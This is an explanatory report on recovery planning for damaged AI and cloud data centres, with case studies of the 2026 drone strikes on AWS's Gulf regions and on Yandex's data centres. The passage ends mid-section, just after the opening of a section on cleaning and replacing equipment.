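# Recovery planning for damaged AI data centres: hardware reserves, supplier priority and alternate sites

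## What does it mean to recover an AI data centre?

An AI data centre is a building, or a campus of buildings, whose computers train and run artificial intelligence models. Accelerators, which are chips such as graphics processing units (GPUs) that perform many calculations in parallel, do most of the arithmetic. Fires, floods and equipment faults have always been able to disable such a site. Armed attack became another threat in 2026, when Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centres in the Gulf in March and Ukrainian drones hit those of the Russian technology company Yandex in October. Recovery planning is what an operator arranges beforehand so that it can repair a damaged site, replace what it lost or run the work elsewhere.

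"Recovered" can mean several things. A company may restore its chatbot from another country while the original building stands empty. Or it may get every machine running again but permanently lose some customers' files. The outcome depends largely on which parts of the site were damaged.

### From the grid connection to the storage

Engineers usually size a data centre by its IT load, the electrical power its computing equipment draws, in megawatts (MW). This excludes cooling and electrical losses. *Data Center Power*, a reference page from the engineering body IEEE, puts the consumption of smaller company data centres at 1 to 20 MW and that of the largest cloud facilities at 100 MW or more. A site that large needs its own substation and a connection to the high-voltage transmission network. If an attacker cuts this **grid connection**, the whole site loses power unless it can generate its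 own, and the utility, rather than the operator, may have to repair the connection.

The **main transformers** step the transmission voltage down to a level that the site can distribute. The site cannot use grid power without them, so operators tend to install one more than they need. The extra unit protects against the failure of a single transformer but offers little protection against a strike on the yard where they all stand. Power then passes through the **switchgear**, the breakers and relays that distribute it among the buildings and cut off a faulty circuit before the fault spreads. A hall that loses its switchgear has no power even if the transformers still work.

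**Batteries and backup generators** keep a site running through a power cut. The batteries, housed in an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), carry the load until the generators start. Losing this equipment doesn't stop the site, but leaves it unprotected against the next cut. Some AI sites are designed without it. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes the company's Fairwater data centre near Atlanta, where the GPU fleet has neither on-site generation nor a UPS because Microsoft chose a location with a very dependable grid and preferred to save money and building time. If the grid connection is cut there, the accelerators stop at once.

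Nearly all the electricity turns into heat, and the loss of **cooling** shows faster than the loss of any other part. In the newest systems, liquid carries the heat away. NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* describes a mixture of 75% water and 25% propylene glycol flowing through cold plates that sit directly on the processors. Vertiv's *Why your liquid cooling investment needs dedicated power protection* says that when the pumps stop, a high-power chip can reach its thermal limit in under a second and shut itself down. Vertiv sells the protection it recommends, but *Why the seconds after failure matter to data centre cooling*, from the engineering consultancy Cundall, also finds that water temperatures in a dense data centre climb within seconds of a power cut. A drone that hits only the cooling plant can therefore shut down a hall of undamaged accelerators.

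The **racks** are the cabinets that hold the accelerators, so losing them means losing computing power. The **network** connects the racks to one another and to the outside world. If the internal links fail, the racks are cut off from one another and any job that spans many of them stops. If the external fibre fails, the machines may still run, but nobody can reach them.

The last part is **storage**, which holds customers' files, training data, weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and checkpoints. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model in training, from which the run can resume on other machines. No supplier can replace lost data, so it can be recovered only if a copy exists elsewhere.

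### Data, service and capacity

After a strike, an operator aims to restore data, service and computing capacity. Restoring data means that people can read their files again. Restoring service means that users can do what they did before, wherever the machines are. Restoring computing capacity means having as much working hardware as before the damage. Data can travel over fibre and a service needs only enough machines somewhere, but replacement hardware has to be delivered by lorry, so the three goals can be met at very different times.

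Yandex is a clear example of how services, data and capacity can recover at different speeds. After the strikes on its data centres in October 2026, the company had restored what it called the "key functions" of all its services by 29 October, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» после атак на дата-центры восстановил ключевые функции всех сервисов* (2026). That is less than full service. Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) reports the company's 10 November figures, with access restored to 97.16% of the customer data in its cloud and the other 2.84% unrecoverable. The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026) cites an unnamed industry source's estimate that replacement equipment could take up to six months to arrive. If that is right, capacity may not return until about April 2027.

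The gap is wider at Amazon. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) quotes a statement that Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, made about six months after the strikes. By then, most customers had resumed work in other regions, but AWS was still replacing the damaged infrastructure and had given up on recovering data that existed only in one part of its Emirati region.

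That "part" was an availability zone, which cloud companies normally use to guard against the loss of a building. AWS's *Availability Zones* defines it as one or more data centres with their own redundant power, networking and connectivity inside a region. Zones lie up to 60 miles (about 100 km) apart, close enough for a customer to keep a continuously updated copy of its data in a second zone. AWS designs them so that no single utility failure, water disruption, fibre cut, earthquake, fire, tornado or flood disables two at once. That list does not include war, and an attacker with several drones can target several zones. Jabbour concludes in *When data centres become targets* that resilience against this kind of attack requires a second region and sometimes a second country, where rules on keeping data at home become an obstacle.

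### How long, and how much lost

Planners set a target for each kind of loss. The recovery time objective is the longest a service may be down after the damage before the harm becomes unacceptable. The recovery point objective is how much recent work or data an operator accepts losing, measured as the time between the last good copy and the damage. AWS's *Disaster Recovery (DR) objectives* notes that the recovery time objective is a limit for a single event, so a low average downtime over many small outages does not satisfy it.

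As an illustration, the operator of a chatbot service might set a recovery time objective of one hour because other businesses have built products that stop working when the chatbot does. It might set a recovery point objective of five minutes, meaning that it could lose at most the last five minutes of conversations and account changes. The model itself is easy to protect from loss because its weights stay the same from day to day and the operator can store a copy at another site in advance.

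In a training run, by contrast, no customer is waiting for an answer, so the developer might accept two weeks of standstill. Suppose it saves a checkpoint every hour on the site's own storage and copies one to another city every six hours. A fire that destroys the storage would also destroy the hourly checkpoints, so the recovery point objective for the loss of the site can be no shorter than six hours. The machines must then redo the lost work. In *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems*, the US government's standard guidance on the subject, Swanson, Bowen and colleagues (2010) tell planners to count such reprocessing towards the total outage they can tolerate.

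A large training run needs thousands of accelerators in one place, so its looser time target does not make it easier to recover. A chatbot can keep running on a fraction of its machines, with slower answers or a cap on use.

A tighter recovery target costs more to meet, but it reduces the cost of an outage by shortening it. Swanson and colleagues draw the two costs as curves and put the best choice where they cross. But an operator wants the lowest total cost, which may lie at a different point.

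### Repair, replace, relocate

An operator can recover from damage by repairing its equipment (which includes cleaning it), replacing what is beyond repair, or relocating the work to machines elsewhere. After serious damage it will probably do all three at once, and they serve different goals. Relocation can restore a service quickly, but it adds no capacity, so if the machines at the other site were already busy, somebody else's work has to stop.

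Each of the usual preparations shortens one of these routes:

- A **hardware reserve** is equipment that the operator bought before any damage and kept to replace losses. It mainly speeds replacement, by removing the lead time, which is the wait between placing an order and receiving the goods. Spare parts speed repair in the same way.
- **Supplier priority** also speeds replacement, by moving the operator up the queue. It can rest on a contract or on a priority-rated order, which the law obliges a supplier to fill before ordinary ones.
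- An **alternate site** is a facility that the operator has arranged in advance to take over work from a damaged one. It speeds relocation, provided that it has spare capacity, meaning working computers that stand unused or do work that can be interrupted.

Swanson and colleagues listed much the same options in 2010: agreements that give a customer priority for shipments, equipment in storage, and compatible equipment already running at another location. They also noted that stored equipment ties up money and can go out of date.

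The value of a preparation depends on the critical path, the chain of dependent tasks that sets the earliest date a site can return to service. Saving three months on a task outside that chain does not bring the date forward. For example, a large stock of spare accelerators does not help a hall that has no transformer.

### Why AI sites are harder to replace

The 2010 guidance was written for ordinary servers, which an agency could put in any decent computer room. AI hardware is harder to house. Microsoft's Fairwater racks draw about 140 kilowatts (kW) each, and a row of them draws about 1,360 kW, which is more than the smallest company data centres in IEEE's range use. Before renting an empty hall for such racks, an operator has to check whether the hall can deliver that much power to so small an area.

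Recovery also has to include checking the liquid cooling system, which connects the racks to the building through pipes, pumps and heat exchangers. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researcher Lockwood records 72.6 miles of mechanical piping and 120 miles of underground medium-voltage cable. Uptime Institute (2026), which studies data-centre reliability, warns operators that one cooling failure can affect several chassis (the enclosures that hold the servers) and that liquid-cooled equipment can last less time on battery power.

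Recovery also depends on the links between the chips. Each Fairwater rack holds up to 72 GPUs on very fast internal connections, and a single network joins the racks into one machine. Microsoft put the building on two storeys to keep the cables short. For a large training run, the same number of accelerators spread over ten rented sites would not be an equivalent replacement. This difficulty is smaller for a company that already owns several such sites. Microsoft has built a dedicated long-distance network between its own, partly to shift different kinds of work among them. Answering users' questions can also be divided among sites far more easily than training can.

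The shortage of AI chips may be the hardest obstacle to recovery. *Securing the Stack* (American Security Project, 2026) finds that demand for AI computing exceeds supply, and notes that a fully fault-tolerant design duplicates the entire system, including the accelerators. Few operators will leave a second set of accelerators idle when customers are waiting to rent the first. An operator whose hardware is damaged must therefore look for replacements in a market that is already short of them.

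### The example site

Recovery times and costs are easier to follow with one fixed example. Operators publish little about their layouts, so this report uses an invented site and an invented strike on it.

The site has 100 MW of IT load in four equal halls, and draws 125 MW in total with cooling and losses. Three main transformers feed it, each with a capacity of 75 megavolt-amperes (MVA), which means each delivers at most 75 MW and in practice somewhat less. Any two can carry the whole site, and the third is a spare. This arrangement is common. Bizety's *AI factory power grid overview* (2025) describes a 200 MW site with several 100 MVA transformers, one more than it needs.

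The strike burns out one hall and drives soot into a second. It also destroys two of the three transformers. The remaining two halls are clean and intact, but the surviving transformer cannot power the whole site.

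## What happened to the Amazon data centres struck in March 2026?

AWS had two cloud regions in the Gulf, each with three availability zones, when war broke out between Iran and the US and Israel in late February 2026. According to Haranas, the Bahrain region opened in 2019 and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) region in 2022. Both were general cloud regions rather than AI sites, and their customers, including banks, payment apps and a ride-hailing company, rented servers, storage and databases. The case is still useful for recovery planning because AWS published its estimates during the recovery.

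### The strikes

At about 4:30 p.m. UAE time on 1 March, objects hit a data centre in AWS's mec1-az2 zone and started a fire. IsDown's *Increased Error Rates* (2026), a monitoring service's copy of AWS's updates, shows that the company at first described only "a localized power issue". Firefighters had cut the power to the building and its generators, so the generators could not help, however much fuel they had, and AWS had to wait for permission to restore power.

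The next morning, AWS began investigating faults in another UAE zone, mec1-az3, and in one of the Bahrain zones. Records in IsDown and Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) show the two notices within three minutes of each other. Later that day AWS confirmed that drones were responsible. They had struck two facilities in the UAE directly, and another had landed close enough to a Bahrain facility to damage it. The company reported structural damage, power loss and, in some places, water damage from firefighting.

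AWS has never published an inventory of what it lost. The closest available record is an internal document from the first days, which Business Insider saw and described in an article that JBizNews reposted as *Amazon says 3 data centers were damaged by drone strikes*. At one site, probably in Dubai, a direct hit caused major structural damage and knocked out 14 racks of cloud servers and five other racks. Water stood 3 to 4 cm deep before receding to less than 1 cm. The air handlers lost power, and some also failed mechanically. A small fire broke out at another site, which nobody could enter at the time without government approval.

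Nineteen racks is not many for a large data centre, which can hold hundreds or thousands. The count is early and partial, and an offline rack may be repairable. But if the count is roughly right for that building, most of the servers there probably stopped because they lost power or cooling, not because the drone wrecked them.

*AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (w.media, 2026) reported a second disruption there on 24 March, amid drone activity. *Iran Strikes Leave Amazon Availability Zones "Hard Down" in Bahrain and Dubai* (Kantrowitz, 2026) reports that a further strike caused a fire on 1 April. Bahrain's Interior Ministry confirmed a fire at a company's facility after an Iranian attack but did not immediately name the company (Yahoo Finance, *Amazon's cloud business in Bahrain damaged in Iran strike, FT reports*). The loss of a second zone in April took the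 whole Bahrain region offline. Kantrowitz also reports several hits on the UAE sites, so some of the damage there may date from after the first two days.

### From "multiple hours" to "unable to restore"

AWS's public recovery estimates lengthened from hours to months. The table takes them from copies of AWS's status feed that IsDown and Pingoru made in March, and from Sentivel's *Is Amazon Web Services down?*, a later copy. Dates are in US Pacific time, as in AWS's updates.

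| Date in 2026 | UAE region | Bahrain region |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | "Multiple hours" | No estimate yet |
| 2 March, morning | "At least a day" | "At least a day" |
| 2 March, afternoon | "Prolonged" | "Prolonged" |
| 30 April | "Several months" | "Several months" |
| 15 September | Data held only in mec1-az2 cannot be restored; next update "in the coming months" | Data held only in the region cannot be restored; next update in early 2027 |

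AWS's figure of "at least a day" was a minimum, so it was never strictly wrong, but a customer could easily have read it as a forecast. AWS said at the time that it had to repair buildings, cooling and power systems, coordinate with local authorities and keep its staff safe. It could not have known how long this would take while it was still waiting to enter some of the buildings. It warned of a "prolonged" recovery, yet repeated the "at least a day" figure for the UAE the same evening.

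On 3 March AWS stopped posting public updates and began messaging affected customers directly. When w.media checked the public dashboard three weeks later, the 3 March entry was still the latest, although Bahrain had just suffered its second disruption. The next public estimate, on 30 April, was "several months". Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026) took this to mean that full recovery could take nearly half a year. AWS suspended billing in both regions.

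The September announcement ended customers' hope that all the data in the damaged buildings could eventually be recovered. Markovic (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* that the UAE loss is confined to mec1-az2, the zone that burned on the first day, while the Bahrain loss covers everything that customers had not copied out of the region. AWS is still working on the other two UAE zones, but said that it had "exhausted every option" in Bahrain. It has not said whether fire, water or later strikes destroyed the storage.

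The finding came 198 days after the first strike, so a customer who waited for the repair would have spent more than six months without the data before learning that it was lost.

### Why three zones were not enough

Zones protect customers well when their failures are independent. If each of three zones independently has a 1% chance of failing in a given month, the chance of losing at least two in the same month is about 0.03%, or 1 in 3,400. That calculation does not hold for a drone campaign, because the failures share a cause.

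The design worked for most of the first day. AWS's main storage service, S3, is built to survive the total loss of one zone, and it kept operating normally while mec1-az2 was offline. AWS reported that customers who ran their applications across several zones were unaffected. When mec1-az3 failed too, attempts to store and retrieve files began to fail at high rates.

AWS then changed the software so that S3 could work with the remaining infrastructure. By 3 March customers could store new files and read them back, but full access to older files still depended on repairing the damaged sites. One would expect this if S3 spreads the pieces of each file over several zones, because it can place new files entirely on working machines, while an old file may have too many of its pieces in buildings without power.

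Databases have a related problem. Many keep three copies, one in each zone, and accept changes only while a majority of the copies can communicate. This rule prevents two disconnected parts of the database from both accepting changes and ending up with different contents. With two zones out, the last zone may hold a complete copy but still be unable to accept changes. One remedy is to add copies in another region until a majority can communicate again. MongoDB, whose database service runs partly on AWS, offered customers this option on 2 March, along with moving the whole database or waiting, according to its status log, *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026).

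In the UAE, machines already running in mec1-az1, the zone that survived the first strikes, kept running. But on 2 March customers could not start new ones anywhere in the region, because the systems that launch and manage machines were failing. The web console and command-line tool for controlling machines broke down as well. By 3 March AWS was allowing a limited number of launches, and it planned to relax the limit only once S3 and its DynamoDB database service had recovered and there was enough capacity.

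So customers could carry on if they already had enough machines running in mec1-az1, but not if they had planned to start replacements there after a disaster. Some work was still running normally on 30 April, as heise online's *After drone attack* reports, but AWS said the region could not reliably support customers' applications. In September, AWS listed mec1-az1 among the affected zones without explaining what had changed.

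Capacity would have been a problem even with perfect software. On the first day, with only one zone lost, AWS warned of delays in the other two because so many customers were trying to start machines there. Three zones of equal size can carry their full load after losing one only if each was at most two-thirds full beforehand, and after losing two only if each was at most one-third full.

### How customers moved

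The outages disrupted a large part of the UAE's digital economy. EMARKETER's *Drone attacks on Middle East AWS facilities disrupt UAE digital services, fintechs* lists disruption at the ride-hailing service Careem, the payment apps Alaan and Hubpay, Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank and Emirates NBD. Some customers were working again within a day or so, but others had to wait for AWS to restore enough of the region for them to copy their data out.

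Careem, a ride-hailing company based in Dubai, moved its operations to other AWS regions overnight, according to Tech Newsday. It did not have to wait for repairs in the UAE, where AWS had still not restored the region nine months later. A ride-hailing app can run on ordinary servers, which AWS rents out in dozens of places. The operator of a large AI model would also need to find free accelerators, so one night is closer to a best case than a typical time for an AI service.

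Kong, which sells software for managing the traffic between applications, had a harder time because it moved to Bahrain. According to Kong's *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026), most of the company's services recovered on 1 March, while only one UAE zone was down, but failed again early the next day when a second zone went down. Kong's engineers then began moving everything to the two healthy zones in Bahrain and expected to finish within a few hours. Two hours later, AWS services they needed there were not responding.

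Kong had nearly everything running again by the morning of 3 March, about 26 hours after the renewed failure. Two days later its engineers found that some network addresses still directed customers to the failed UAE region. Kong's backup region, Bahrain, was in another country but within range of the same attacker. Errors returned in late March as the Bahrain region deteriorated, and on 2 April Kong declared an "indefinite outage" and told customers to move to its regions in Europe, Australia, India or the United States.

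Customers hosted in Bahrain had more warning. On 2 March, when two of the region's zones were still healthy, AWS advised them to copy their data elsewhere. According to MongoDB's log, its customers could no longer modify their databases in Bahrain by 26 March, and by 1 April those databases were not operating at all and could not be moved or restored from backups held there. This suggests that customers had a little over three weeks to act. AWS later said that most customers had moved before the region became unavailable.

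Moving data out of a damaged region also uses some of the region's remaining capacity, because the data has to be read before it can be copied. AWS therefore gave priority to restoring the tools that customers needed for backup and migration. An internal memo that Kantrowitz saw in early April told AWS's own teams to shrink their services to the minimum needed to support customers' migration, and to free as much capacity as possible for customers. An operator of a damaged AI site might likewise have to choose between using its surviving machines to serve users and using them to get data out.

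AWS recommended regions in the United States, Europe and Asia Pacific, but rules on where data may be kept limited some customers' choices. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* counts customers bound by such rules among those affected. A bank barred from storing its records abroad can't copy Careem's solution unless the regulator makes an exception or another suitable site exists inside the country.

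### Replacement, and the reasons for the delay

AWS has not said which replacement equipment it has ordered for the UAE, when it will arrive or whether it will go into the same buildings. For Bahrain, it promised in September to support its customers "in the long term", without mentioning replacement. Sentivel's 18 November copy of the status feed still showed a major outage in both regions, and its latest updates were from September. By 5 December, AWS had announced neither a restoration nor a date for one. *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*, published by Tom's Hardware, reported that the UAE was considering underground data centres.

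Several things could have delayed AWS's recovery, and it has published too little to show how much each contributed, so these nine months should not be read as the time it takes to rebuild a data centre. Access was clearly an obstacle in the first days, when AWS needed official permission to restore power at one site and staff needed permission to enter another. Safety may have been an obstacle for longer, since facilities in both countries were hit repeatedly. Equipment may also have been slow to arrive, but without an inventory nobody outside the company can tell whether AWS was waiting for transformers, cooling plant, servers or none of these. Money was probably not the main constraint for a company that, by Haranas's figure, has committed $220 billion to capital spending in 2026.

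The war also gave AWS a reason to delay installing new servers, even if it had them. A ceasefire had eased the fighting by early May, but Tech Newsday reported that instability was still affecting investment and that another developer, Pure Data Centre Group, had paused its planned projects in the region. In September Markovic thought AWS's sites were unlikely to be spared further attacks. Another drone strike could have destroyed new servers installed in Bahrain that month, whereas in Europe they could have immediately served the customers who had moved there.

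## How did Yandex recover after the strikes of October 2026?

Ukrainian drones hit three of Yandex's data centres between 8 and 11 October 2026. The company runs a search engine, a taxi app, email, payments and online storage, and it rents servers to other businesses through Yandex Cloud. Three weeks after the first strike, the key functions of all its services were working again, although industry sources expected replacement equipment to take up to six months. Yandex seems to have restored service mainly by moving work into other buildings.

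Yandex had fewer places to relocate than AWS's customers in the Gulf, many of whom moved to Europe or the United States. Fortune's *'This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race'* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes a Russian policy that requires companies to store their data in Russia.

### Three sites in four days

Drones first struck the data centre at Sasovo, in the Ryazan region, overnight on 7–8 October. According to SecurityLab's *Минцифры готовит резервный аэродром для серверов* (2026), a fire broke out and the site had to shut down. It held tens of thousands of servers and two supercomputers, and Yandex said at first that it could not tell whether the infrastructure could be repaired. On 9 October the company reported damage at its Kaluga site, where several modules, or self-contained sections, were completely out of action. A third strike, overnight on 10–11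 October, shut down a data centre in the Vladimir region.

Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia's internet into crisis* counts six major Yandex data centres. Three escaped the strikes: another in the Vladimir region and one each in Ivanteyevka and Mytishchi, near Moscow. A SecurityLab blog post, *Где находятся дата-центры Яндекса и что известно об их мощности* (2026), lists only five main sites, based on Yandex's public description. The sixth may be the data centre of more than 40 MW that the company announced for 2026 in Yandex Cloud's *Infrastructure updates*, close to its existing Vladimir site.

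Yandex lost three of its six sites, but not necessarily half its computing capacity. Kaluga is the largest of them, with 63 MW and 3,800 racks according to another SecurityLab blog post, *Дата-центр «Яндекса» в Калуге* (2026), and it seems to have lost only some of its modules. Like AWS, Yandex has said little about the damage, so outsiders can't work out what share of its machines it lost.

The strikes also disrupted companies that kept their data on Yandex's infrastructure. Meduza lists banks, retailers and news sites, including the supermarket chain Magnit and the property site CIAN. Yandex's customer support tools depended on the damaged sites and failed too. Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *"Яндекс" заявил, что максимально ускорит восстановление дата-центров* (2026) reports that Yandex asked people to write to its services' social media accounts instead.

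### Why the drills were not enough

BBC News Russian, cited by Meduza, found that Yandex had practised for the loss of a data centre by regularly shutting down one of its six sites and shifting the load to the others. Such a drill can confirm that the remaining sites have enough spare machines to cover for one, and that engineers know how to redirect the traffic.

Covering for the loss of three sites is much harder than covering for the loss of one. Six equal sites can absorb the loss of one if each is normally no more than five-sixths full, but they can absorb the loss of three only if each is no more than half full. A drill for losing one site would not show whether that much hardware was free.

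Even the first strike seems to have gone beyond what Yandex had rehearsed. Only Sasovo was down on 8 October, nominally the same situation as in the drills, but Meduza reports widespread outages after each of the three strikes. In a drill, engineers can choose the moment, check beforehand that every copy is up to date, and switch the site back on if something goes wrong. They can do none of this after a fire. Cloud customers who rent servers at one site may also stay offline until they set up replacements elsewhere, even if Yandex moves its own services smoothly.

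Meduza concludes that Yandex had not designed its data centres with drones in mind, citing an 11 October change to the user agreement that classed drone attacks as force majeure, an event outside the company's control. This is weak evidence about the buildings, since Yandex could have protected them against drones before it changed the agreement. The outages and the one-site drills are better evidence that Yandex had not planned for an attack on several sites.

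After the third strike, Yandex Cloud announced that it had switched to "emergency mode". SecurityLab linked the announcement to problems in ru-central1-a, one of the platform's availability zones. Eldar Murtazin, an analyst at Mobile Research Group, told the news site Fontanka that the switch meant the company had "run out of spare capacity".

Murtazin was an outside observer, but Yandex's actions fit his interpretation. It advised cloud customers to arrange backup capacity with three competitors, Selectel, K2Cloud and VK Cloud, which a company with plenty of free machines would be unlikely to do. Meduza's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drone strikes* (2026) reports that Yandex also restricted downloads from Yandex Disk, its online storage service, to keep other services working.

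### How services and data came back

Almost all the public information on the recovery comes from Yandex or the Russian government. The table combines reports by SecurityLab, Meduza and Vedomosti with three others that carried Yandex's statements: the Moskva news agency's *Восстановлен доступ к 96% хранящихся на «Яндекс Диске» данных*, ServerNews' *Доступ более чем к 97 % данных Yandex Cloud восстановлен* (2026) and Kommersant's *«Яндекс» восстановил доступ к 99,5% данных на «Диске» после атак на дата-центры* (2026).

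| Date in 2026 | Days after first strike | Reported progress |
|---|---|---|
| 14 October | 6 | Most important services moved to backup sites |
| 26 October | 18 | Supercomputers moved, but not yet running |
| 28 October | 20 | 96% of Yandex Disk data accessible |
| 29 October | 21 | Key functions of all services restored |
| 10 November | 33 | 97.16% of Yandex Cloud customers' data accessible, 2.84% lost |
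| 19 November | 42 | 99.55% of Yandex Disk data accessible |
| 2 December | 55 | 99.99% of Yandex Disk files accessible |

The services people use every day came back first. On 13 October, two days after the last strike, the radio station Business FM reported in *«Яндексу» удалось всего за несколько дней починить многие продукты и сервисы* (2026) that many products were already working. By 14 October, Yandex had moved its most important systems to backup sites and was still moving the rest.

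Yandex Disk gives an idea of what "key functions" meant on 29 October. A day earlier, people could upload, download and synchronise files, but in a web browser they could not download folders, albums or several files at once, and Yandex told them to use its desktop program instead. By 19 November, Kommersant reports, the main functions were all back, including automatic photo uploads, video playback and downloading a folder as an archive. Disk therefore took up to three weeks to go from usable to nearly normal. Packing folders and playing video both require extra server work, so Yandex may have left them until it had more capacity.

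Yandex restored access to most of the 4% of Disk data that was missing in late October. It said that it was spreading its capacity over outside sites and returning files gradually to keep the service stable. Some users had all their files back while others were still waiting. In November, Yandex told users that files they could not yet open were not necessarily lost. By 2 December, when Yandex gave its own account of the recovery, Vedomosti put the accessible share at 99.99%.

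Yandex Cloud permanently lost 2.84% of the data. Meduza quotes the company as blaming "critical damage to equipment" and the lack of backups on the platform. According to ServerNews, customers who had used the platform's backup tools kept all their data. Because the figure measures the share of data lost rather than the share of customers affected, a small business that kept its only copy on a destroyed machine could have lost everything even if most customers lost nothing.

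Yandex has since turned backups on by default for new virtual machines (rented shares of physical servers). Customers previously had to switch them on, and can now opt out. The change should protect customers who never thought about backups, but its value still depends on where Yandex keeps the copies.

Yandex declared the cloud data lost 33 days after the first strike, while AWS took 198 days. Yandex's customers therefore learned much sooner that they had to rebuild their records from other sources. The difference may reflect access to the buildings or the kind of damage, but neither company has explained enough to show which.

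### Where Yandex found the capacity

Yandex had intact machines at its other sites and perhaps in the undamaged parts of Kaluga. On 14 October Maksut Shadayev, the head of Russia's digital ministry, said the ministry had helped Yandex find additional data centres. He did not say who owned them, how many systems Yandex had moved or when it expected to finish its repairs, according to SecurityLab.

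The minister credited backup infrastructure that Yandex had prepared in advance. Oraz Durdyev, who heads an association of digital platforms, gave a similar explanation in *Эксперт рассказал, благодаря чему "Яндекс" смог оперативно восстановить данные* (2026), published by the state news site Vesti. He said the platforms keep synchronised copies of their data at separate locations. The explanation is plausible, because a rented hall is of little use to an email service if the only copy of the emails has burned. However, both the minister and Durdyev were defending their sector after an embarrassing failure.

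Yandex's preparations still fell short, because it needed a ministry to find it more space. SecurityLab concludes that losing several sites at once can leave even a large operator dependent on the state and the rest of the industry. Relying on them worked for Yandex partly because it is so important to Russian daily life. A smaller company could not count on a minister to make the calls, and the calls would not have helped Yandex if the owners of other sites had had no room.

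Ordinary servers also made the move easier. If the blog post's figures for Kaluga are right, the site can supply at most about 17 kW per rack, roughly an eighth of what a rack draws at Microsoft's Fairwater data centre. An AI company that lost several Fairwater-type sites would have far fewer suitable halls to choose from and could not expect to match Yandex's three-week timeline, even with the same official help.

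The outside capacity was also exposed to attack. Drones hit a data centre and AI hub of Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, in Balakovo on 14 October, and four days later they struck a St Petersburg data centre serving the social network VKontakte, according to Fortune. VK Cloud, one of the three competitors that Yandex had recommended, belongs to the same group as VKontakte. A customer who moved there from Yandex would have had reason to worry again within days, whether or not VK Cloud used that building. Kong had made a similar move in March, from the UAE to Bahrain.

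By 10 November, Yandex was still distributing its cloud over a growing number of new, independent locations in the Russian regions. Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost* describes new availability zones at secret locations. Before the strikes, the company had planned to open its next zone beside an existing one in the Vladimir region. The delay between the two would have been less than a millisecond, but the same raid could have reached both.

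Yandex could do all this before replacing the destroyed hardware, by combining its surviving machines with outside sites, holding back some functions and sending some customers elsewhere. It is not known how much each of these contributed. Yandex has not disclosed how many servers it rented, bought or rescued from the damaged halls, so some of the machines now running may be new. But key functions returned 18 days after the third strike, far too soon for the replacement that industry sources expected to take six months.

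### Did the strikes damage the supercomputers?

Yandex trains its AI models on three supercomputers, called Chervonenkis, Lyapunov and Galushkin. Chervonenkis ranked 19th in the world in 2021. Chervonenkis and Lyapunov were in Sasovo and Galushkin was in Vladimir, so the strikes shut down the buildings that housed all three.

Four computing specialists told the science outlet T-invariant that they were convinced the strikes had seriously damaged Yandex's computing capacity. Meduza republished their argument on 15 October in *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex's data centers could set back Russia's AI development* (2026). They based it largely on how Yandex cools its halls. Fans draw in outside air through filters and blow it past the racks, so they could have carried soot from a fire onto electronics that the flames never reached. Yandex had begun introducing liquid cooling in the summer, which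 the specialists thought would protect the equipment better, but they doubted that it had converted every site. T-invariant estimated that cleaning could take months and that replacing ruined NVIDIA chips could take years because the chips are scarce.

Yandex contradicted this on 26 October, saying that all three machines were undamaged and that it had moved them to new sites. The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026) notes that this was the company's first comment on the machines since the attacks began.

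The specialists had good reason to expect soot damage, but that doesn't prove there was any. A fire in one hall of a large site can leave the air in another clean, especially if somebody stops the fans in time. Yandex was in a better position to know, because its staff had handled the machines. It also had reasons to play down any damage, since it wanted to reassure its customers and avoid telling Ukraine that a strike had succeeded. Moving the supercomputers doesn't show whether they were damaged, because Yandex would have had to take them out of an unusable building either way.

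Some coverage still treated the damage as fact. On 14 November the magazine TechRadar published Udinmwen's *Strikes on 20-petaflop supercomputers ignite foreign cloud migration* (2026) under a page title that listed the supercomputers as damaged, but the page title adds no evidence. On balance, Yandex's denial deserves somewhat more weight than a prediction based on the cooling system, but it will remain unconfirmed until outsiders can see the machines at work.

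Yandex's supercomputers were not working on 26 October. The company described what they would do "once brought back online", and Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026) quotes it as saying that they were "now being deployed". On 10 November, ServerNews repeated that they had escaped damage but did not mention a restart, so it is unclear whether they are running again.

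Even if Yandex is right, the two machines from Sasovo stood idle for at least 18 days and the one from Vladimir for at least 15. A source close to the company told Forbes Russia that the three machines work independently, so Yandex could move them to different places, an option the owner of a single large cluster would not have.

Whether the strikes caused a setback of years depends on the condition of Yandex's supercomputers, which remains unresolved. Mikhail Klimarev, who heads the activist group Internet Protection Society, told the Associated Press that the strikes put Russia "far behind in the AI race". He said this before Yandex had commented on the supercomputers. If they are intact, the delay to Yandex's training may be closer to the time it takes to reinstall them, but a delay of years is plausible if the fires ruined the accelerators.

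### The six-month forecast

People in the IT market told Kommersant, for a report of 12 October, that replacement equipment could take up to six months. They expected Yandex to buy through several channels, some of them foreign, in "the most expensive market in recent years". Sergei Kudryashov of Strategy Partners said that a global shortage of computing power, especially AI accelerators, had begun since Yandex built these data centres. Most of the experts whose views the Associated Press gathered on 22 October thought repairs could take months, if not years.

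Less than a third of the six months had passed by 5 December, so the forecast could still prove right, or even too optimistic. Yandex's progress reports in November covered recovered data and new locations, but not deliveries to Sasovo, Kaluga or Vladimir. Yandex may decide never to refill some of those halls, now that Ukraine has shown it can hit them.

Meduza predicted on 12 October that a full recovery would probably take months. That may well prove true of the hardware, although most users had essential services back by the end of October. Yandex probably now has less spare capacity than before the strikes, and losing another site could take services down again.

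## What can be cleaned and reused, and how long does the rest take to replace?

Smoke and water usually spread further through a data centre than flames do, so much of the equipment that stops working after a strike may still be usable. Cleaning a hall takes weeks or months, but replacing a transformer can take more than two years. An operator therefore needs to find out quickly what it can save, so it can order the rest immediately.

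### From making the site safe to switching it on

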